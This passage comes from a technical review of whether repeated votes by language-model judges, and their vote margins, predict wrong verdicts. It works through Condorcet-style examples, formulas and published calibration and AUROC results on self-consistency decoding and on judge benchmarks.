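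The same formula shows when the vote share is calibrated. For a 90% share to mean a 90% chance of being right, items with *q* = 0.9 must be nine times as common as items with *q* = 0.1. For a 60% share, items with *q* = 0.6 must be one and a half times as common as items with *q* = 0.4. The density *f*(*q*) = 2*q* meets this condition at every share. A flat density gives an error rate of 50% at every margin.

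### A worked example with ten votes

Suppose a judge gives ten votes on each of 1,000 items, with two options and ties broken at random. The items come in three groups:

- 600 clear items, with *q* = 0.95
- 250 borderline items, with *q* = 0.6
- 150 misleading items, with *q* = 0.05

A single run is right 72.75% of the time on average. The table compares this example's error rates with those Condorcet's formula gives for *p* = 0.7275.

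| Vote | Items | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Error rate by Condorcet's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 451 | 90 | 20% | 0.005% |
| 9–1 | 247 | 48 | 19% | 0.04% |
| 8–2 | 89 | 14 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 7–3 | 72 | 12 | 17% | 1.9% |
| 6–4 | 91 | 28 | 31% | 12% |
| 5–5 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

For a 10 to 0 vote, the true odds that the verdict is right are about 4 to 1, but Condorcet's formula gives about 18,000 to 1. Borderline items almost never produce a unanimous vote. Clear and misleading items are equally likely to produce one, and there are four times as many clear items as misleading ones.

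Close votes are wrong more often than the rest, with errors in 31% of the 6 to 4 verdicts. But they are a minority, and among the votes that aren't close, the error rate is lowest at 8 to 2 and rises again toward unanimity. Over all 1,000 items, vote margin predicts error with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Suppose a developer escalates every vote of 7 to 3 or closer to a human. This sends about 214 items for review and catches about 65 of the 217 errors. The other 786 verdicts still have an error rate of 19%, only slightly below the 22% rate across all verdicts before escalation.

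How useful the margin is depends mostly on how strongly the judge prefers the wrong answer on the items it tends to get wrong. Suppose the 150 misleading items in the example have *q* = 0.4 rather than 0.05, so that the judge still tends to get them wrong, but only slightly. The margin is then far more useful, because only 0.3% of the 10 to 0 verdicts are wrong, compared with 45% of the 6 to 4 verdicts. The same escalation rule escalates 335 items and catches 149 of the 177 errors, and the error rate among accepted verdicts falls to 4%.

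(The number of unanimous votes shows that Condorcet's model is wrong here, even without labels. With *p* = 0.7275 for every item, only about 4% of the votes would be unanimous, and in the original example 45% are. But this shows only that *q* varies between items, and not how many of the unanimous verdicts are wrong.)

### Noise and lean

A majority verdict can be wrong for two reasons. When *q*, the probability that a single vote is correct, is above one half, the judge tends to be right, but sampling noise can still produce a wrong majority. When *q* is below one half, the judge tends to choose the wrong answer. Collecting more votes reduces the errors caused by sampling noise but makes the errors caused by the judge's own tendency look more certain.

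This is how the expected number of errors in the original example changes with the number of votes:

| Votes per item | Errors on clear items | Errors on borderline items | Errors on misleading items | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 142.5 | 272.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 67 | 150 | 217 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 150 | 155 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that both effects happen exponentially fast. For two options, their bound on the chance that *n* votes produce a majority for the judge's less likely answer works out to

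$$\left(4q(1-q)\right)^{n/2}$$

With ten votes and *q* = 0.95, the bound is about 0.02%. It is the same for *q* = 0.05, so on a misleading item the chance that the majority of ten votes is right is at most about 0.02%. With *q* = 0.6, the bound for ten votes is 82%, too loose to be informative.

Nearly all of the 65 errors that the escalation rule caught came from noise. Fewer than 2 of the 150 misleading items had a vote of 7 to 3 or closer. The developer could have fixed most of these errors without human review by running the judge another 90 times on the items with close votes.

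With unlimited votes, the margin in this example becomes misleading. The borderline items all have a margin of 0.2 and a correct verdict, while 20% of the items with a margin of 0.9 have a wrong one. The AUROC falls to 0.35, so a developer would catch more errors by escalating the *lopsided* votes. The pattern reverses if the misleading items have *q* = 0.4 instead, because 37.5% of the verdicts at a margin of 0.2 are then wrong and none of those at 0.9 are. A margin that still predicts errors after hundreds of votes therefore reflects weak leans, while one that predicts them only when there are few votes may reflect noise.

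Li and Long also measured how often wrong answers win. They sampled nine solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. Each model produced the right answer at least once but outvoted it on 6.6% of the problems, and never produced it on about another fifth. Wrong solutions to a math problem can split their votes among several answers, so some of these votes may still have been close. When a judge chooses between two answers, all its wrong votes go to the same one.

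Lean may also be stronger in models that reason before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that turning on reasoning made a model's wrong answers match each other more often in all ten comparisons.

If a judge is wrong more often than right on enough items, adding votes can lower its overall accuracy. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an example in which 70% of items have *q* = 0.9 and 30% have *q* = 0.4. One vote is right 75% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 79% with five votes and then falls toward 70%, because extra votes quickly remove random errors on the easier items but only slowly make the majority wrong on the harder ones. Liu also cites a test by Khan and colleagues in which the accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge fell slightly as the number of votes increased.

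The dividing line of one half applies only when there are two options. Suppose a judge can return three verdicts and picks the right one in 40% of runs. With enough votes, the right verdict will lose if the other 60% all go to one wrong verdict, but it will win if they split evenly between the two wrong ones. Liu proves that with three or more options the accuracy of voting depends on how the wrong votes are spread, so *q* alone does not determine whether the winning verdict is right.

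### What repetition reveals without labels

Without reference labels, no number of repeated runs can distinguish a reliably right judge from a reliably wrong one. If the 150 misleading items in the original example had *q* = 0.95 instead of *q* = 0.05, the judge would produce just as many 10 to 0 votes, 9 to 1 votes and so on, because each split is equally likely at both values. But the error rate among unanimous verdicts would drop from 20% to less than 0.01%.

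Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, works out how well one can measure agreement from a limited number of runs. The quantity Nowak estimates is the self-consistency error, which is the chance that a new run disagrees with the model's own most likely answer. For one item with two options, it is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. If we draw *N* items at random and run the judge *n* times on each, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

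$$\frac{1}{8N}+\frac{1}{\pi n}+\frac{1}{2Nn}$$

The first term is the error from seeing only some of the items. The second reflects a bias, because the judge looks more consistent than it is when there are only a few votes. The third comes from the randomness of the votes. For a fixed budget of *B* runs, the bound is lowest with *N* = √(π*B*/8) items and *n* = √(8*B*/π) runs on each. With 10,000 runs, that is about 63 items with 160 runs each.

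That is many more runs per item than most people use. Nowak's bound covers the worst case, in which every item is close to an even split, so a judge that rarely splits would probably need fewer runs and more items. The bound's larger limitation for studying judging errors is that it concerns agreement. In the worked example, the average self-consistency error is 13.75%, while a single run is wrong 27.25% of the time. The whole gap comes from the misleading items, where the judge disagrees with its usual verdict in 5% of runs but is wrong in 95%.

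Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, developed a rule that keeps sampling until it can certify, with a chosen level of confidence, that the leading answer is the model's most likely one. For two options, the expected number of votes is roughly

$$\frac{2}{m^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *m* is the long-run margin and *ε* is the acceptable chance of a mistake. With *ε* = 5%, an item with *q* = 0.95 needs about 7 votes and an item with *q* = 0.6 needs about 150. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this dependence on the squared margin is unavoidable in the hardest cases, so halving the margin means roughly four times as many votes. But an item with *q* = 0.05 also needs only about 7 votes, and the answer that the rule certifies there is the wrong one.

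### What two labelled runs reveal

A developer with some labelled items can learn more. In *Two Calls, Two Moments*, a companion to the paper on how voting can help or hurt, Liu (2026) asks what one can conclude from running a model just twice on each labelled item. The share of single runs that are right gives the average of *q*. The share of items on which both runs are right gives the average of *q*², because the runs are independent given the item. Together, these determine how much of the variation comes from differences between items:

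$$\rho = \frac{E[q^2]-E[q]^2}{E[q]\,(1-E[q])}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the correctness of two runs on the same item. At *ρ* = 0, every item has the same *q* and Condorcet's model holds. At *ρ* = 1, the judge is either always right or always wrong on each item, so repeated runs add no information.

In the worked example, *ρ* is 0.52. After one wrong vote, the next vote on the same item is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 27% for a vote on a random item.

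Many different distributions of *q* have the same two averages, so Liu calculates the highest and lowest accuracy that any of them allows. For the worked example, the accuracy of a three-vote majority must be between 70% and 80%, and it is actually 76%. The range for unlimited votes is much wider, from 54% to 92%, with a true value of 85%. Even if the developer knows both averages exactly, the judge could lean the wrong way on between 8% and 46% of items. A developer can therefore use two labelled runs to assess fairly well whether a third vote is worthwhile, but can learn very little from them about how often the judge leans the wrong way.

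Liu also tested small models on judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether two questions are duplicates. On the first task, Qwen2.5-7B judged 8,192 items twice at a temperature of 0.2. It was right both times on 6,869 items, wrong both times on 1,272, and gave different answers on 51. Escalating only the disagreements would have missed all 1,272 repeated errors. Taking five votes changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

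Higher temperatures produced more disagreement and more errors for voting to remove. On the duplicate-question task, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2 lowered *ρ* from 0.87 to 0.23. The accuracy gain from five votes rose from roughly zero to 2.6 percentage points, but the accuracy of a single run fell from 65.3% to 60.2%. Voting removed only part of the added noise, so the five-vote majority at temperature 2 was still less accurate than one run at 0.2.

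### Why accuracy gains can't validate the margin

Liu's work on voting curves shows that a developer cannot test the margin indirectly by checking whether accuracy improves as votes are added. If one item has *q* = 0.95 and another has *q* = 0.05, the expected number of correct majority verdicts on the two together is exactly one, however many votes the judge casts. Such pairs do not affect how accuracy changes with more votes, but they add wrong verdicts with wide margins.

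Liu gives two densities that have the same accuracy at every number of votes:

$$f_1(q)=1+\tfrac14(2q-1), \qquad f_2(q)=f_1(q)+4\left(q(1-q)-\tfrac16\right)$$

Both densities give 54% accuracy with one vote and approach 56% with unlimited votes. But according to the formula for the error rate at each margin, as the vote approaches unanimity, the error rate approaches 37.5% for the first density and 12.5% for the second. A developer could trust unanimous verdicts much more in the second case, but couldn't learn this from a graph of accuracy against the number of votes.

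The direct test is to collect votes on labelled items and count the errors at each split. Liu proves that *J* labelled runs per item determine the accuracy of majority verdicts from up to *J* votes, but in general not from more, however many items there are. The same limit applies to the error rate at each split, because the formula for a ten-vote split involves averages of powers of *q* up to the tenth. A developer who plans to rely on ten votes therefore needs labelled items with ten votes each.

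## What did self-consistency decoding show about agreement and accuracy?

Researchers compared vote counts with known answers for problem-solving models before they did so for judge models, so most of the evidence on agreement and accuracy comes from math problems and exam questions. Early results were encouraging, but later ones are more mixed, and some of the reasons for the mixed results matter even more for judges.

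### The original observation

Language models do better on multi-step problems when they write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Models usually generated one solution by taking the most likely token at every step. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency decoding, which instead samples many solutions to the same question and takes a vote, returning the most common final answer.

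In one example from the self-consistency paper, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he cycled between the stops. Google's PaLM model, taking the most likely token each time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

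Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones, because different valid solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. Choosing the most common answer among 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each solution by the probability PaLM assigned to it didn't improve on this, because those probabilities were about equal.

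As a side result, Wang and colleagues found that the model was more often right on GSM8K questions where the winning answer had a higher vote share. They suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty, which would give a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". Their evidence was a plot for one benchmark, where the answers are numbers and the models of the time still made many mistakes.

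### Agreement as a confidence score

Lyu and colleagues tested this idea much more widely. They drew 40 samples at temperature 0.4 for each question in nine datasets, covering math word problems, questions that require combining several facts, planning and reasoning about relationships. They then used the vote share, the margin and an entropy-based score as confidence figures, and evaluated each with the Brier score:

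$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and reporting 50% confidence in everything always scores 0.25. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Vote share | Margin | Entropy-based score | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
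| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154–0.181 | not available |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271–0.273 | not available |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.249 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | not tested | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | not tested | 0.324 |

The stated confidence came from asking the model how sure it was, in words or as a percentage. For GPT-3.5-turbo, stated confidence did worse than reporting 50% every time. All three vote-based measures beat the alternatives in the table. The margin was close to the best of the three for every model, so Lyu and colleagues recommend it as a default.

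Three to five samples were enough for a notable improvement, and the scores usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Writing an explanation before the answer improved the scores of every model except the smallest Llama. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to make them worse, though the evidence is only one pair of models. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored between 0.215 and 0.220 on the three measures, where lower is better, compared with 0.183 to 0.205 for the original.

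The Brier score also improves with accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models or prompts. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores a worse 0.16, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Some of the benefit of explanations may therefore come from better answers rather than better confidence figures. Comparing confidence measures on the same model largely avoids this problem.

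Lyu and colleagues also in effect simulated escalation with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on two of the datasets. They replaced the model's least confident answers with the correct ones, replacing as many answers as the model had got wrong. Accuracy rose most when they chose the answers by agreement, so agreement identified errors better than stated confidence did.

### Do wrong answers scatter?

Wang and colleagues had assumed that wrong answers differ from one another. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, split this assumption into three statements that they could test:

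- A correct output resembles the other correct outputs more than an incorrect output does.
- Correct outputs resemble each other more than incorrect outputs resemble each other.
- A correct output resembles all the other outputs, right or wrong, more than an incorrect output does.

They generated 30 outputs per item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured similarity mainly by how many words two outputs shared. The eight datasets covered question answering, summarization and writing database queries. All three statements held on average in every dataset.

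Only the third statement is useful when nobody knows which outputs are correct. Xiao and colleagues turned it into a confidence score by averaging each output's similarity to the others. The best version had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 on two question-answering datasets and 0.76 on database queries, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for token probability. These AUROCs are calculated over individual outputs, so the score probably does well partly by identifying outputs that differ from the others for the same item. A vote margin can't do this because it gives only one number per item.

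The pattern also depended on the model. On two of the three database-query datasets, it was weaker for a model given extra training on such queries than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra training may make a model's wrong outputs more alike.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering came after most of this work. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of them on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They compared the vote share with the confidence that the models stated, averaging the stated figures over the samples that gave the majority answer. They also tried the plain average of the two signals. The table shows the AUROC for each:

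| Subject | Vote share, 2 samples | Vote share, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Agreement was informative in every subject, and more so with more samples. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so many answers tie. The models' stated confidence did slightly better than agreement with the same number of samples, and combining the two signals with two samples beat either one alone with eight. The signals evidently help detect partly different errors. In law, however, agreement did better than stated confidence with eight samples (0.668 versus 0.594).

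This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who found that stated confidence was worse. The models and the test are different. A model that reports 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong gets a perfect AUROC, but a poor Brier score if it is often wrong.

Some individual results are also weaker than the averages suggest. With eight samples, vote share had an AUROC of only 0.597 for Qwen3-30B on GSM8K, the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues first found that agreement correlated with accuracy. Newer models solve most GSM8K problems and may repeat their remaining errors across samples.

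Longer reasoning may make agreement a weaker predictor of correctness. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at high and low reasoning effort. For the same total number of tokens, agreement predicted correctness markedly less well at high effort. Part of the gap may arise because longer solutions allow fewer samples within the same token budget. But the gap also fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match each other more often.

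### High agreement on hard questions

The largest direct test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), gives the clearest reason for caution about high agreement. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

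Ding measured the rank correlation between the vote share and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Even a perfect ranking reaches only about 0.87 when half the answers are right, so these values are stronger than they look. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement.

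The correlation was lowest for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. Its samples agreed more than those of the smaller models, with a vote share of at least 0.8 on 77% of entries (an entry is one participant's set of 50 samples for one question). Of those high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong. The next table compares four of the settings on GPQA Diamond. Its error rates for lower agreement are calculated from Ding's other figures.

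| Model | Entries with a vote share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 59% | 28% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 52% |

Accepting only high-agreement answers from GPT-4.1 would have lowered the error rate from 52% to 48%, which hardly justifies drawing 50 samples. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the same rule would have lowered it from 42% to 28%. About two-thirds of low-agreement answers were wrong in all four settings, but the reliability of high-agreement answers varied.

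Many of the confident errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a vote share of at least 0.8 with no more than 30% of the samples correct. Some of the agreement also reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the same content won under every ordering for only 35% of the questions.

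The data have some weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and a few GPQA questions may have wrong reference answers. Ding reran 48 questions with known model versions and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the mini version without being more accurate. A smaller check on Claude models gave a similar result. Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. But its overall accuracy of 58% is surprisingly low for such a recent model, so this check deserves less weight.

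The problem isn't specific to GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that even the answers with the highest agreement were unreliable.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. Escalating low-agreement questions from a smaller model to a larger one worked less well. It answered at most 36% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-4.1 mini on these questions, so sending it the hard ones didn't help.

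Zhang and colleagues asked where agreement on wrong answers comes from. They used other runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement that GPT-4.1 models showed when the majority was wrong. On AIME, it reproduced 59% to 78%. Allowing the model's preferences to differ between runs more than accounted for the rest, and such differences are plausible because the participants used different prompts. When they tested five open models with the same procedure throughout, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

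These results support the assumption that repeated runs are independent for a fixed item and prompt. A high probability of one wrong answer on each run is enough to produce a large majority for that answer.

### Yes-or-no questions

Many judge verdicts have only two options, so tests on yes-or-no questions are closer to judging. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, drew 25 samples per question from five open models. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training.

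Majority voting was not consistently more accurate than a single sample. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension set, the gain ranged from about zero to 6 percentage points. On the forecasting questions, both single answers and majority answers were right about half the time. In math and code, an outside check can pick out a correct answer from many samples, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that without such a check, extra samples mostly repeat the model's misconceptions. In a later version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, they accept that majority voting can work well on problems with checkable answers, but warn against treating agreement as proof that an answer is true.

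The contrast may partly reflect the prompts, which asked for just "YES" or "NO". Wang and colleagues found that when PaLM wrote out its reasoning, voting raised its accuracy on BoolQ from 74.2% to 78.4%, and on StrategyQA, another set of yes-or-no questions, from 75.3% to 81.6%. Voting can therefore help even when there are only two options.

A failure of voting also doesn't prove that the margin is useless. On the common-sense questions, single answers from gpt-oss-20b were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. If both figures are correct, then on the questions with wrong majorities, at least 39% of the votes were correct on average, even if every correct majority was unanimous. The wrong majorities were therefore fairly narrow on average, and the margin might have flagged many of them. The drop is large enough that these figures warrant some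 caution.

### What carries over to judging

A problem usually has many possible wrong answers, but a judge choosing between two answers can give only one wrong verdict. Suppose a model has to compute f(2) itself, where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. Flipping the last sign gives 28, squaring instead of cubing gives −16, and forgetting to multiply the 9 by 2 gives 9. If the model makes a different slip each time, its wrong answers differ and the vote share is low. A judge choosing between 0 and 28 can make the same slips, but whenever they lead it to reject the correct answer, 0, it votes for 28.

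The table shows the vote share after many runs, first with two options and then with wrong answers spread evenly over nine alternatives.

| Chance that one run is right | Vote share, two options | Vote share, ten possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When wrong answers are spread across many alternatives, the most common answer's share of the votes falls as the chance of being right falls, so that share works as a measure of accuracy. With only two options, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so the share rises again once the chance of being right drops below one half.

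Random guesses also agree more often when there are fewer options. Five guesses all match 1 time in 16 with two options, but only 1 time in 10,000 with ten. Even with two options, guessing produces few unanimous errors. If a judge guesses on 30% of items and is right in 95% of its runs on the rest, fewer than 2% of its 5 to 0 verdicts are wrong. A consistent preference for the wrong answer produces far more unanimous errors than guessing does.

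Real wrong answers also scatter much less than random ones. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched, using two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off and on:

| Benchmark | Possible answers | Match rate if wrong answers were spread evenly | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.11 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |
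| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.33 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |

With two options, the match rate is always 1. Going from four options to ten barely changed it, so counting the options overstates how much wrong answers scatter. Whether one wrong answer is especially tempting seems to matter more. A judge often faces that situation, for instance when the worse of two answers is longer or better presented.

Ding's results fit this explanation, since agreement tracked accuracy better on AIME than on GPQA Diamond for every model. But the two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. In tests by Del and colleagues, the vote share across eight samples did worse on GSM8K, which has free-form answers (AUROC 0.707), than on multiple-choice math questions from MMLU-Pro (AUROC 0.776). An open answer format therefore helps only if the model's errors differ from run to run.

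This makes a high vote share weaker evidence that a judge's verdict is correct. When a model gives the same free-form number 95% of the time, random slips are an unlikely explanation, because they would rarely produce the same number. With only two possible verdicts, many different slips can favor the same side, so a 95% share doesn't rule them out. The calibration results of Lyu and colleagues may not carry over to judges either. The winning answer's vote share can fall well below one half on a free-form question but not when there are only two verdicts, so a judge's vote share can't indicate that its verdict is probably wrong.

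The case for treating a close vote as a warning is stronger. Sampling noise affects judges as well as solvers, and if only one verdict is correct, a judge that changes its verdict between runs must be wrong in some of them. When the runs split evenly between two verdicts, the vote gives no reason to prefer either, so picking one is right about half the time. This holds no matter how many wrong answers the original question allowed. Tests on problem solving can't show how many of a judge's errors come with close votes.

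## Do close votes flag wrong verdicts in tests on real judges?

Few studies have collected what this question requires, which is several votes from one judge on items with reference labels. Their results suggest that verdicts with split votes are more likely to be wrong, but that most wrong verdicts come without a split. Some studies measured how well the votes rank errors, some measured calibration, and one measured both on the same verdicts.

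### Most errors come with unanimous votes

The study that measured both, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), tested models on grading student work. Seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, each received a question, a student's response and one rubric item, and answered yes or no to whether the response satisfied the item. Some of the models reasoned at length before answering. The responses came from three labelled datasets on chemistry, general science and electronics. Each model voted five times on each item, at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7.

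Vote share was poor at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 to 0.58 for the three smaller models, depending on the dataset, and 0.54 to 0.56 for the four larger ones. Asking a model once how confident it was worked slightly better, with averages from 0.57 to 0.64.

The AUROC is low mostly because the models' votes rarely split. All five votes agreed on 89.5% of the items, while 6.1% split 4 to 1 and 4.5% split 3 to 2. About 26% of the majority verdicts were wrong. If half of the split verdicts were wrong, making them no better than coin flips, they would still contain only a fifth of all the errors, and 23% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong. The AUROC would then be about 0.57, close to what Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured. A split can therefore be a strong warning even when the AUROC is low.

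Vote share is nearly useless for automatic grading. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated what percentage of verdicts a school could accept while keeping errors among them to 10%. With vote share as the confidence score, the school could accept at most 0.4% in every group of models and every dataset, because no cut-off is stricter than unanimity. With stated confidence, it could accept between 0.5% and 31%.

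Frontier models show a similar pattern when they answer questions themselves. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam and calculation questions, along with variants that reworded the question, shuffled the options or changed the prompt in other ways. The original answer was wrong 34% of the time when answers were inconsistent across variants (a consistency score below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 6% when they were consistent, so the odds of error were about eight times as high. But only 10% of the cases were inconsistent, so 60% of the errors were in the consistent group. Accepting only consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

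The same arithmetic applies to any warning that appears on only a tenth of the items, although this test used answers rather than verdicts and changed the prompt instead of resampling.

Some judges split their votes even less often at temperature 0. When Ayyagari ran Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on Arena-Hard, only 0.13% of the pairs of verdicts on the same item disagreed. A single dissenting vote out of ten makes 20% of an item's pairs disagree, so the judge can have split on at most 0.65% of the items. The study had no reference labels to count Haiku's mistakes, but a vote margin could have flagged almost none of them.

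### Is the vote share calibrated?

Radharapu and colleagues measured the calibration of vote share for eight judges that reason before giving a verdict. Three were general models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B), and three were versions of these with extra training for judging, called J1. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS 20B, send each token through only part of the network.

Each judge voted ten times on pairs of answers at temperature 0.7. PPE Correctness contains pairs from five benchmarks with checkable answers, and PPE Preference contains human preferences, which are a less certain standard of truth. The other two benchmarks are JudgeBench and RewardBench, an easier mixture of chat, safety, coding and reasoning. The table gives the ECE of the majority's vote share, where 0 is perfect:

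| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.154 | 0.143 | 0.171 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.261 | 0.310 | 0.259 | 0.075 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.128 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.031 |
| Llama Scout | 0.294 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.200 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.137 | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.109 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.249 |
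| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.103 | 0.193 | 0.100 | 0.028 |

The gap between vote share and accuracy was more than 10 percentage points in 23 of the 32 combinations. Within PPE Correctness, it ranged from 2 points for GPT-OSS on math to 47 for Llama Scout on code. A confidence figure that the judge stated in a single run had a lower ECE than vote share in 20 of the 32 combinations, at about a tenth of the cost. (A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations did better than either on most of the benchmarks except RewardBench.)

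The Llama judges were overconfident, meaning that their votes agreed more often than their accuracy justified. The most extreme case was Llama Scout on code, with an ECE of 0.47. In a separate single-run test, it was right on 50.1% of those pairs, which is about chance. If its vote share was higher than its accuracy throughout, its average vote share was about 97%.

### Why easy benchmarks flatter the vote share

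With two options, the ECE of vote share has a simple upper limit. Suppose seven of ten votes on an item are correct. The majority is right with a share of 0.7, so the share is 0.3 below the ideal confidence of 1. If only three votes are correct, the majority is wrong with a share of 0.7, which is 0.7 above the ideal confidence of 0. In both cases the gap equals the fraction of wrong votes. The ECE averages these gaps and lets those in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so

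$$\text{ECE} \le 1 - \text{accuracy of a single run}$$

A judge that is right in 94% of its runs can't have an ECE above 0.06, even if its votes are always unanimous and give no information about which verdicts are wrong. This probably explains most of the low figures for RewardBench, where the eight judges were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 67% on JudgeBench. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the votes help identify wrong verdicts. The student-work graders were wrong on about 26% of items, so their average ECE of 0.229 was close to the limit.

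The results for Qwen also look inconsistent with this limit. Radharapu and colleagues describe the Qwen judges as underconfident, with vote shares lower than their accuracy. On math pairs, Qwen 32B was right 95.6% of the time in the single-run test, so its ECE should be at most 0.044, but the reported figure is 0.290. Either Qwen 32B was much less accurate in the runs used for voting than in the single-run test, or many of those runs did not count as a vote for either answer.

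The contrast between overconfident Llama judges and underconfident Qwen ones may come partly from the judging format rather than the models. The Llama judges named the better answer directly, while the Qwen judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 and the higher score won. A tie produced no winner, and if tied runs counted against the majority, they would lower the vote share without making the verdict less accurate.

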